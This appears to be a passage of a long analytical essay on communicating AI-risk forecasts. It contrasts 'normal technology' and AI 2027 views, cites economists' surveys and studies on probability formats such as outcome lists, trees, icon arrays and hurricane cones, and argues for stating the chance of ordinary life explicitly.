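Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Society adapted to both over decades and stayed in control of them, but the results surprised people. Many readers had assumed that "normal" meant mundane or predictable, so Narayanan and Kapoor clarify in their guide that it doesn't. AI has already had effects that few observers foresaw, such as the popularity of AI companions and the delusions that some people develop after long conversations with flattering chatbots.

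Narayanan and Kapoor also expect work to change almost completely in the long run. Before the industrial revolution most jobs were manual, but today many factory workers monitor and program machines. They predict that a growing share of jobs will similarly consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. If a lorry drove itself on the motorway, its driver might still inspect it, secure the load, deal with customers and do the paperwork.

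In this future, AI would eventually matter as much as electricity did, so it isn't business as usual in the sense used here, but it would look that way for a while. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think those years depend too much on what people decide to do. Their argument therefore supports the status-quo reading much better for a ten-year risk estimate than for one covering the whole century.

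Even over ten years, a listener can't simply combine one view's risk estimate with another's ordinary future. Hubinger's 10% presumably depends on AI becoming extremely powerful within the decade, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. If they are right, a listener who pictures an ordinary 2036 will be correct but may still have misunderstood what Hubinger meant. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who look for a middle position between their view and *AI 2027* may end up with an inconsistent mixture.

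Someone who worries about misuse can consistently expect both a serious risk and an otherwise ordinary future. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts their account of slow change in the job market but worries much more about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Someone with his views could give a fairly high p(doom) and still expect life to go on much as before if the worst didn't happen.

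Kapoor and Narayanan think society can manage those dangers with stronger defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. They don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. Their original essay left out military AI, which they thought needed a separate analysis, so it barely covers one of the ways AI could quickly disrupt ordinary life.

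### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't put probabilities on their predictions, but economists have made similar forecasts with numbers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's. In the slow scenario, for example, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

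The table gives the average probability the economists assigned to each scenario and their median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The InvestmentNews article *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists the participation forecasts for all three scenarios.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Unemployment in 2030 | Unemployment in 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
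|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 5% | 5% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 5% | 6% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 6% | 6% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 58.3% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. That would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger, roughly the amount the American economy has grown since 2016. The superforecasters' median for the rapid scenario was 4.0%, and the AI specialists' was 5.3%. No group's median came close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario resembles American growth during the post-war boom, which averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

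The economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that earlier technologies, such as electricity, cars and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These forecasts are the best quantitative support for the status-quo reading. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress. If the economists are right, much of the other 90% could have unemployment and growth rates familiar from history.

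Life in the rapid scenario would still differ from life today in ways those two statistics don't measure. The economists expected about 10 million fewer people to be in the labour force because of AI, and 62% of working hours to involve generative AI by 2050. They thought the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the share was last that high in 1939. But the economists expected Americans to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 6.7.

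The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that labor force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61%. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full forecasts, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in that scenario.

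The survey's design may have made the forecasts more conservative. It prominently displayed historical data beside each question, which Karger and colleagues think could have pulled answers towards past rates. The sample may also lack the most extreme optimists about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. By contrast, five years of growth at the economists' rapid rate would leave the economy only 6–7% larger than five years at their slow rate.

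### Whether it arrives, and what happens if it does

Two people can expect ordinary life for different reasons. Suppose Erin thinks very powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 90% chance of changing society greatly within that time if it does arrive. Frank puts the first chance at 90% but the second at only 20%, because he expects firms and governments to be slow to use it. Multiplying the two numbers gives 18% for each person. Leaving aside what weaker AI might do, both therefore give an 82% chance that society won't change greatly in those 20 years.

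If very powerful AI then arrived early in the period, Erin's estimate would rise from 18% to 90%, while Frank's would rise only to 20%. Listeners who expect an ordinary future should therefore know whether their expectation is more like Erin's or Frank's, because news about what AI can do gives Erin a reason to change her mind but hardly matters to Frank.

The economists in the survey disagreed mainly about Frank's question. Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030 to each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% to disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario was likely. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about AI.

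That 0.3% is so small partly because the economists broadly agreed that rapid progress would add little to growth, typically about one percentage point. They disagreed substantially about how likely the rapid scenario was, with a quarter giving it a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only one point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. The same gap would matter a great deal among people who expected growth of 30% after rapid progress. Some economists may also have pictured more powerful AI than others did when they read the same scenario, in which case part of the disagreement that looks economic is about AI.

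A small pilot study in 2025 found a similar pattern. METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, with a two-year period before 2029 matching the progress made in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR measured progress by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer models. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

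Most of that gap closed when METR asked them to suppose AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%. But the two groups still disagreed widely about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, chosen as signs of very fast growth or instability, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the experts' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained.

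The pilot is only suggestive because it had just 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups were still partly disagreeing about AI. The events were also so extreme that an answer under 0.5% doesn't mean the forecaster expected life to stay ordinary.

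### The evidence at the end of 2026

AI's abilities have since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, or help substantially, by 2040. In November 2026, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

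The American economy looks much less unusual. HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that unemployment was 4.0% in November. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) found that productivity in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. Karger's economists had forecast yearly productivity growth in 2030 of 2.0% if AI progress was slow, 2.5% if it was moderate and 3.2% if it was rapid. Productivity is therefore growing at close to the slow scenario's rate, even though AI in mathematics has gone well beyond the literature reviews in that scenario.

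Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that this is what they described. Like chess, mathematics suits AI because a computer can check each step of a proof immediately and a failed attempt harms nobody. Programming at an AI company is also a favourable case, because the staff know the tools better than anyone and face little regulation. Most of the economy consists of hospitals, shops, schools and building sites, where their argument implies much slower change.

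The *AI 2027* forecasters can say the same of their own view. In November 2025, three of them and Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Both sides agreed that the world will probably still look basically the same in early 2029 as it does today, and that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect progress to accelerate sharply only once AI has fully automated AI research, and they can count the code AI now writes as a step towards that.

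Low unemployment in 2026 therefore does little to settle the argument. Suppose the normal-technology view had implied a 95% chance that unemployment would be below 5% this year, and the *AI 2027* view a 90% chance. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely should now give the first about 51%. Low unemployment is much better evidence against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment.

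The two sides agreed that AI in early 2029 won't be able to discover new science independently, and the Riemann proof is harder to reconcile with that prediction. The prediction hasn't strictly failed, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach until the late stages, and mathematics doesn't require experiments. But AI came close to independent discovery more than two years early, which is a reason to expect very powerful AI sooner. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly a hospital would change once it had such AI.

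### What would change each side's mind

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor said their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. In their guide, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly without human help. They have also predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear evidence that AI could outdo trained people by a meaningful margin at either task would count against them well before the effects showed up in unemployment figures.

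The word "deployed" matters because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory and then release it. They expect it to need long practice in the real world first, so most of the slow adjustment would happen before it existed. Karger's economists instead imagined AI surpassing people by 2030 and the economy then taking decades to catch up. Both accounts imply a fairly ordinary 2035. But if a laboratory produced strong AGI in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to abandon their forecast, while the economists could keep theirs.

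The *AI 2027* forecasters should become less confident if their dates pass. In late 2025, the three who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. If it arrived later, that would show only that their timing was wrong. They could conclude that they were also wrong about how fast society would change only if AI fully automated its own research without progress speeding up much, or if strong AGI were widely available for several years while firms still hired people for most jobs.

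AI companies may provide the earliest evidence on both questions, because they use AI more than almost any other employer. If AI writes most of their code but their research speeds up only modestly, something else must be limiting the research, such as the time experiments take or the supply of chips. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If research speeds up severalfold, very powerful AI is likely to arrive sooner, and the next question would be whether productivity also jumps at ordinary firms that buy the same systems.

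## Ways of presenting the odds, and the evidence on which work

Two people could both put the risk of extinction at 10% even if one agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the next decade and the other agrees with *AI 2027*. Listeners can't tell from that number which view a forecaster holds. They could if the forecaster gave a partition, which is a list of non-overlapping outcomes that covers every possibility, with a probability for each.

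### Lists of outcomes

Christiano's figures form a list like this, and so do Aaronson and Barak's five worlds, with the probabilities Metaculus users gave them. A list prevents the status-quo reading only if it includes ordinary life as an entry. If a forecaster gives 10% to extinction, 10% to permanent dictatorship and 80% to "everything else", a reader can mistake the 80% for the chance of ordinary life as easily as they could the original 90%.

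Journalists may also report only one entry. In the survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of reaching it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could kill millions of people. That sentence leaves out how the experts spread their other 80 points, and that damage without any deaths could count as catastrophic.

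Even the full set of five levels wouldn't show how likely life is to go on as usual, because MIT FutureTech's definitions cover kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and mass surveillance. AI that did very little and AI that cured cancer without hurting anyone would both score near the bottom.

### How the list changes the answers

A drawback of lists is that the way the outcomes are divided affects the probabilities people give them. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people's estimates are biased towards equal probabilities for each category, which would be 50% each for two categories and 20% each for five. Whoever writes the list can therefore change people's estimates without giving them any new information.

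Suppose Gina, after long thought, would give 10% to catastrophe, 60% to a transformed world in which people survive, and 30% to ordinary life. Suppose also that any list pulls her answers halfway towards equal shares. (The size of the pull is invented.) If a survey splits "transformed world" into four entries, or splits "ordinary life" into four, such as a technical plateau, a ban, slow adoption and disappointing products, her totals change like this:

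| List that Gina sees | Catastrophe | Transformed world | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three entries | 21.7% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| Six entries, four of them transformed worlds | 13.3% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Six entries, four of them kinds of ordinary life | 13.3% | 38.3% | 48.3% |

Gina's opinion is the same in every row, but the last list makes ordinary life look twice as likely as the one before it.

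Researchers can measure this pull by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups. Between Gina's two six-entry lists, ordinary life goes from one entry to four, so its equal share rises by 50 percentage points. Her answer rises by 25 points, so the list pulls her halfway to the equal share. Removing the pull from either answer gives her original 30%. Results from real groups would be less exact, since some people resist the pull better than others, but a large gap between groups would at least give readers a reason not to trust any single list.

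Forecasters could also list possible outcomes themselves before seeing anyone else's list. Or they could answer in stages, first giving the chance that AI transforms the world, then dividing that probability and the remainder among more specific outcomes. Listing more outcomes in which humanity survives then can't change the total for either side, though people may still drift towards 50% at the first stage.

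All this is about people who produce probabilities. Someone reading a finished list doesn't have to estimate anything, but may pick up the bias of whoever made the estimates. The 20% median for "neutral" in AI Impacts' five-outcome question may reflect such a bias.

### A hundred possible futures

A forecaster can also show a 10% risk of catastrophe as 100 small icons, each standing for a possible future, with the ten catastrophes coloured red. The reader can then see the other 90 futures instead of having to work them out from "10%".

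Some of the best evidence on pictures of this kind comes from a study about toothpaste. In *Foreground:background salience*, Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003) told students at two American universities that 30 of every 5,000 people who used a standard toothpaste, priced at $2.29, would develop serious gum disease, and that an improved toothpaste cut that to 15. The students said how much they would pay for the improved toothpaste and rated how much it reduced the risk on a scale of 1 to 7.

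In the first experiment, with 269 students, one group saw only numbers. A second group saw an asterisk for each person who got the disease, with the 5,000 people at risk given only as a number. A third saw pie charts showing everyone at risk. The disease slices were too thin to read accurately, so in the second experiment, with 414 students, Stone and colleagues used bars labeled with the numbers.

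| Display | What it draws | Average price offered | Rated reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (first experiment) | Nothing | $3.39 | 3.93 |
| Asterisks | People harmed | $3.60 | 4.07 |
| Pie charts | Everyone at risk | $2.99 | 2.97 |
| Numbers (second experiment) | Nothing | $3.23 | 3.90 |
| Bars | People harmed | $3.94 | 4.45 |
| Stacked bars | Everyone at risk | $3.12 | 3.27 |

Students offered the most when the picture showed only the people harmed and the least when it showed everyone at risk. The gap between asterisks and numbers could easily be chance, and so could the 12-cent gap between numbers and stacked bars. But the order was the same both times, and the other price differences were clear. Stone and colleagues think the students focused on whatever the display showed. They didn't test attention directly, though students who saw stacked bars said they relied less on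 comparing 30 with 15.

It isn't obvious which group judged the toothpaste better, since halving the risk saves only three people in every thousand from the disease. The effect may also be weaker for AI. The risk in the toothpaste study was 0.6%, and *Probability Size Matters* (Okan, Stone and Parillo, 2020) found that drawing only the people harmed makes less difference when the probability is larger.

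Showing the people who escape harm tells readers how many there are, but not what happens to them. Readers don't need to be told this about gum disease, because people who escape it keep the gums they had. But a chart of AI risk with ten red icons and 90 identical grey ones could make the status-quo reading more likely, because the grey icons look like 90 futures in which nothing changes. The designer would have to colour the 90 as well, using one colour for ordinary life and others for different kinds of transformed world.

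### Counts, percentages and periods

The same information can also be given in words, as in "AI kills everyone in 10 of 100 possible futures". Psychologists use the term "natural frequencies" for counts that follow one group through each step. For example, AI might transform society in 60 futures out of 100 and kill everyone in 12 of those 60. A reader can see that the risk is 12 in 100 overall and one in five if AI transforms society, without multiplying any percentages.

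A count also shows what the number is a share of, which the rain forecasts and the warnings about Prozac left out. But nobody has observed 100 futures and counted the bad ones, so a count can make a personal judgement look like a statistic.

Research on how people respond to counts gives mixed results. Stone and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Michael Siegrist in which, under certain conditions, people were more cautious when they read that 600 out of 1,000,000 people would die than when the same risk was given as a probability. They also cite Kimihiko Yamagishi, who found that people rated events as riskier when both numbers in the ratio were large. "100 out of 1,000 futures" might therefore sound worse than "10 out of 100". An earlier, similar study found no such effect.

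The period over which a risk is stated can also matter. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that driving without a seat belt carried a one-in-100,000 chance of a disabling injury on each trip, and others that it carried a one-in-three chance over 50 years of driving. The two figures describe the same risk, but the people who heard the second were more inclined to avoid it.

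Globaia converts AI forecasts the other way, into yearly risks, so that readers can compare them with safety limits for other technologies. If P is the chance of disaster over n years and the yearly risk p stays constant, then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, roughly a hundred times the one in 10,000 that Globaia gives as the tolerated yearly risk for an existing dam. The comparison is useful, but the remaining 99% a year sounds even more like business as usual than 90% over ten years does. The yearly figure also doesn't show that AI could transform the world in several of those years without a disaster.

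### The space outside a hurricane cone

Weather forecasters have faced a problem very like the status-quo reading. The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps with a white cone that starts at a storm and widens along its expected path. The cone encloses a series of circles, one for each forecast time, each large enough to contain two-thirds of the agency's forecasting errors from the previous five years (National Hurricane Center, 2026). At five days ahead in the Atlantic, the circle has a radius of 200 nautical miles. About a third of the time, the storm's centre ends up outside the relevant circle.

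The cone also shows only where the storm's centre may go, and the storm's winds and floods can reach much further. Fine Day Radio's *National Hurricane Center Unveils New Forecast Cone for 2026 Hurricane Season* says that years of research have found many people mistakenly believe places outside the cone are safe. It gives no percentage, so it is unclear how common the mistake is. AI risk estimates are misread in much the same way, because a forecaster describes one kind of danger and people assume there is no danger outside it.

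People also misread what is inside the cone. Ruginski and colleagues tested five displays in 2016: three kinds of cone, a single line, and an "ensemble" of many possible tracks. People who saw a cone expected more damage at places the storm would reach later, while those who saw the ensemble expected less. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but many people seemed to think the storm was growing.

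*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) followed this up with 182 students in Utah. The students saw either a cone or a set of tracks and judged how large or how strong the storm would be if it hit an oil rig. Neither display gave any information about the storm's size, yet 70% of those who saw the cone said it showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Those who saw the tracks were also more likely to recognise that the forecast became less certain over time (53% versus 39%).

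The tracks caused a different mistake. In a second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right choice was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast. The students picked the farther rig in only 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed the nearer one, but in 304 of 688 when a track crossed the farther one. A third experiment, which let students answer "equal damage", had a similar result. The tracks were only a sample of the paths the storm might take, but the students treated a rig with a line through it as more likely to be hit.

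The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) describes the National Hurricane Center's new map for 2026, which shows storm warnings for inland areas as well as coasts, including places outside the white cone. The center cites strong support from users and recommendations from social scientists. That is weaker evidence than a test of whether people judge their danger more accurately with the new map, and other redesigns of hurricane maps haven't always helped.

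The center is also trying out a wider cone, made of ellipses that should each contain the storm's center 90% of the time. The storm's center is less likely to leave this cone, but the map still needs the warnings to show what people outside should expect. Similarly, if a forecaster widened "doom" to include dictatorship, the remaining probability would cover fewer disasters but would still need a description.

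### Written scenarios

A story can describe a future in far more detail than a list. *AI 2027* describes what happens to people's jobs, health and government after they survive, which no percentage could convey. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers a wider range, with five scenarios from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

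A scenario is one path out of a great many, like a single track on a hurricane map. The students thought that a rig on a track would suffer more damage, and readers of a scenario may likewise treat the path they have seen as much likelier than the ones beside it. Each extra detail makes a story less probable but easier to imagine. For example, "AI takes most office jobs by 2036" is at least as likely as "AI takes most office jobs by 2036, after a general strike and a change of government".

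The title of *AI 2027* has caused some confusion of this kind. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but that AGI was more likely than not to come later. A reader who remembers only the title would overestimate their confidence in that date.

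The number of scenarios can also mislead readers. *AI 2027* has two endings, but that doesn't make them equally likely. The Centre for Future Generations chose its five scenarios to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible, to help policymakers test their plans. Forecasters could attach a probability to the broad kind of future each story illustrates, such as "people survive but lose control", and make clear that the plot is only an example.

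### Trees that begin with the arrival of powerful AI

A probability tree starts with an uncertain event, branches into its possible outcomes, and gives the odds of what follows each one. In AI forecasts, the most useful first question is whether transformative AI arrives, because the probability that it doesn't is the upper limit on the probability of business as usual.

A forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a group known for its forecasting record, gave the numbers for a small tree. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%. If it arrived, there would be a 70% chance of AI causing a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI. Without it, the chance would be 20%. Multiplying along the branches gives:

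| Within ten years | A million deaths from AI | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | 28% | 12% |
| It doesn't | 12% | 48% |

The chance of a million deaths is therefore 40%. Of the remaining 60%, 48 percentage points are worlds without superintelligence, which a reader who saw only the 40% couldn't know. The status-quo reading is less wrong for this forecaster than for Carol, though the 48% still includes worlds that weaker AI has changed a great deal.

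The tree also shows how the forecast should change with the news. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, the forecaster's estimate of the risk would rise from 40% to 70%. A list of final outcomes shows this only if it separates outcomes with superintelligence from those without.

Trees become hard to use as they grow. The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, an interactive website, leads visitors through about 20 questions to one of 28 outcomes, from several kinds of plateau to the ruin of civilisation. It presents that outcome as the future their beliefs imply. But someone who gave 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right given the earlier ones, would have about a 1% chance of getting them all right. The result is one path through the tree, so it has the same weakness as a written scenario.

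McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used trees to look for forecasting questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. Their work is relevant to whether trees help experts find good questions, but it doesn't show whether the public understands a tree better than a percentage.

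### Charts of how much changes and whether it is good

A chart can combine what the five-outcome question and the Technological Richter Scale measure separately, by showing the size of the change on one axis and how good or bad it is on the other. Ordinary life would then have its own region at the low end of the size axis.

Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* discusses a chart of this kind from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. For each level AI might reach, the chart shows how likely good and bad results are. At level 10, where AI defines a new epoch, Silver thinks the outcome would be either very good or very bad, and the chart divides the odds equally between the two.

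Mowshowitz would change the chart's numbers. At level 8, the level of electricity and the internet, he gives at least a 70% chance of an extremely good outcome, which is more optimistic than the chart. At level 10, he thinks the odds are against humanity. He may therefore look like an optimist or a pessimist depending on which level people assume AI will reach, and a single overall p(doom) would hide this.

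He also thinks that most of the reasonable arguments for a good outcome are really arguments that AI won't reach level 10. He would like people who expect AI to stop short of that level to say so, so that everyone can discuss the actual disagreement. The chart makes that easier, because someone can put nearly all their probability at level 8 and still agree that level 10 would be dangerous.

However, Silver's scale doesn't specifically measure change in daily life, which is what the status-quo reading is about. He puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, but he accepts that their effect on daily life isn't obvious to people under a superpower's protection. AI could likewise reach a high level by changing warfare without changing most people's routines. A chart meant to prevent the status-quo reading should measure how much daily life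 changes and label the levels with examples from work, health and government.

People also disagree about where technologies belong on the scale. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 with credit cards, while Mowshowitz thinks it is at best a low 6. He also thinks AI is already certain to reach level 8, even if the models improve no further. Economists who expect AI to add a percentage point or less to growth might well disagree, so leaving the lower levels off a chart would prejudge part of the dispute.

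Silver's chart would need a probability for each combination of size and value to show how the odds are divided among the possible outcomes. His 50/50 split at level 10 is an estimate of how dangerous AI would be at that level, not how likely it is to get there. Globaia's map of 34 futures gives no probabilities, so readers can't use it to work out the odds of an ordinary life.

### Ladders of harm

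A forecaster can also give the odds of progressively worse disasters. One example is the project that Harford described, whose official name is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models each forecast a range of harms, and that the website shows the median of their answers. On 10 September 2026 it gave these chances of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

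| Catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Harford gave the AI figure for 2050 as under 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) makes new forecasts every week, which may explain why its figure differs. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while human experts on the LEAP panel had given 2%. AI matched the accuracy of superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026, but that is only weak evidence about how well it can forecast 2050.

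The second row shows another thing that a p(doom) leaves out. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, the remaining 94% includes roughly 2.5 points of catastrophes from other causes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. (Subtracting medians gives only an approximate answer.)

The lower rungs show how much of the remaining probability consists of lesser disasters. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a major AI accident or attack by 2050 at 62%. That figure includes any catastrophe, so the chance of a lesser disaster is the lower rung's probability minus the higher rung's. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the expert gives about 60% to a serious disaster that falls short of one, and 38% to neither.

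That 38% isn't the chance of ordinary life either, because a ladder of harms has no rung for futures in which AI cures disease, ends poverty or automates most jobs without killing anybody. The ladder corrects the idea that avoiding extinction means avoiding disaster, but readers can still assume that little will change if there is no disaster.

The rungs are easy to misread because most of them combine deaths with money. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death. The essay *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes an earlier ladder, built from prediction markets, whose lowest rung counted each death as $10 million. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic in the MIT survey but would fall below AIRO's $220 billion rung. A reader who hears "a disaster on the scale of 100,000 deaths" could easily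 assume that 100,000 people die, when the forecast also covers a computer failure that does $220 billion of damage and kills nobody.

Forecasts of smaller AI disasters can also help test forecasts of larger ones. If AI causes many more small disasters than the models predicted, forecasters have reason to rethink their odds of large ones. But a good record of forecasting cyberattacks wouldn't prove that anyone could forecast extinction.

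### Hubinger's estimate in three formats

Hubinger gave a figure of ">10% within the next decade" but no numbers for the other outcomes. The versions below use 12% for his figure. Every number in them, including the 12%, is invented for illustration and should not be taken as his view.

As a list, the estimate might read:

> By September 2036, there is a 12% chance that AI has killed everyone, a 12% chance that people are alive but have permanently lost control of their future, a 36% chance that AI has transformed society and people are still in charge, a 25% chance that AI has changed daily life noticeably without transforming society, and a 15% chance that life is much as it was in 2026.

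A reader can see at once that the chance of ordinary life is 15%, not 88%, and that surviving doesn't guarantee a good future. The list doesn't make clear how dangerous transformative AI would be if it arrived. A reader could work that out by adding the first three outcomes and dividing 12 by the total, 60, but few would think to.

As a tree, it might read:

> There is a 60% chance that AI transforms society by September 2036. If it does, there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone by then. If it doesn't, I don't expect it to kill everyone.

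This is much shorter, and it separates the two beliefs that Carol and Dan combined differently. A reader can work out that the overall risk is 12%, that it rises to 20% if AI transforms society, and that ordinary life has at most a 40% chance. The tree doesn't describe what happens in the 48% of cases where AI transforms society and people survive, or show that ordinary life accounts for only 15 of the other 40 percentage points.

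As 100 futures, it might read:

> Imagine 100 possible versions of September 2036. AI has transformed society in 60 of them. In 12 of those 60 it has killed everyone, in another 12 people have permanently lost control, and in the other 36 people are still in charge. AI hasn't transformed society in the other 40. Daily life has changed noticeably in 25 of those, and in 15 it is much as it was in 2026.

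The passage gives the reader all the information in the list and the tree, and the reader can check the arithmetic by counting. A designer could turn it into a grid of icons in five colours. But it is several times as long as Hubinger's sentence and suggests a precision that no forecaster has. Someone who thinks the chance of ordinary life is "somewhere between 5% and 30%" should say that instead of 15%.

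Most headlines have room for only one or two numbers. If a journalist can add just one number to a risk estimate, the chance of ordinary life would do the most to stop readers from taking the remainder as the odds of business as usual, as in "12% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, 15% chance that life stays much the same". Readers would see that the other 73% belongs to neither outcome.

### Which formats have the best evidence

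The table ranks the formats by how well experiments support claims about their effect on readers, not by how much information they contain.

| Format | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of everyone at risk | Two experiments by Stone and colleagues with 683 students in total, both with the same pattern | They measured how large a risk seemed, not what people expected to happen otherwise |
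| Many possible paths drawn together | Three experiments by Padilla and colleagues with 260 students in total, and the earlier work by Ruginski and colleagues | People give too much weight to individual paths |
| Counts instead of percentages | Several experiments on how risky the same numbers seem | The results are mixed |
| Lists of outcomes | Good evidence that the choice of categories changes people's own estimates | This shows a cost of lists, and doesn't show that readers understand them |
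| Trees | Interviews by McCaslin and colleagues with 24 forecasters | They tested a way of finding questions |
| Two-axis charts, written scenarios and ladders of harm | Mainly arguments about what each format includes | The hurricane tracks suggest that vivid scenarios could mislead |

The experiments on pictures and paths used toothpaste and hurricanes, so applying them to AI means guessing that people would react similarly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested two formats on AI risk itself by asking college graduates for the chance of extinction either as a percentage or as "1 in X". But that experiment tested how people express their own estimates, not what they think someone else's estimate implies about the rest of the future.

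The best-tested format may not be the best one for preventing the status-quo reading. A picture of everyone at risk helps people judge the size of the danger, but it may not show what happens in the other 90 futures. A list that includes "life much as it is now: 15%" gives readers the missing number directly. It would take experiments like the direct test described earlier, with different groups seeing the bare estimate, the list, the tree and the 100 futures, to find out whether readers notice that number, remember it or believe it.
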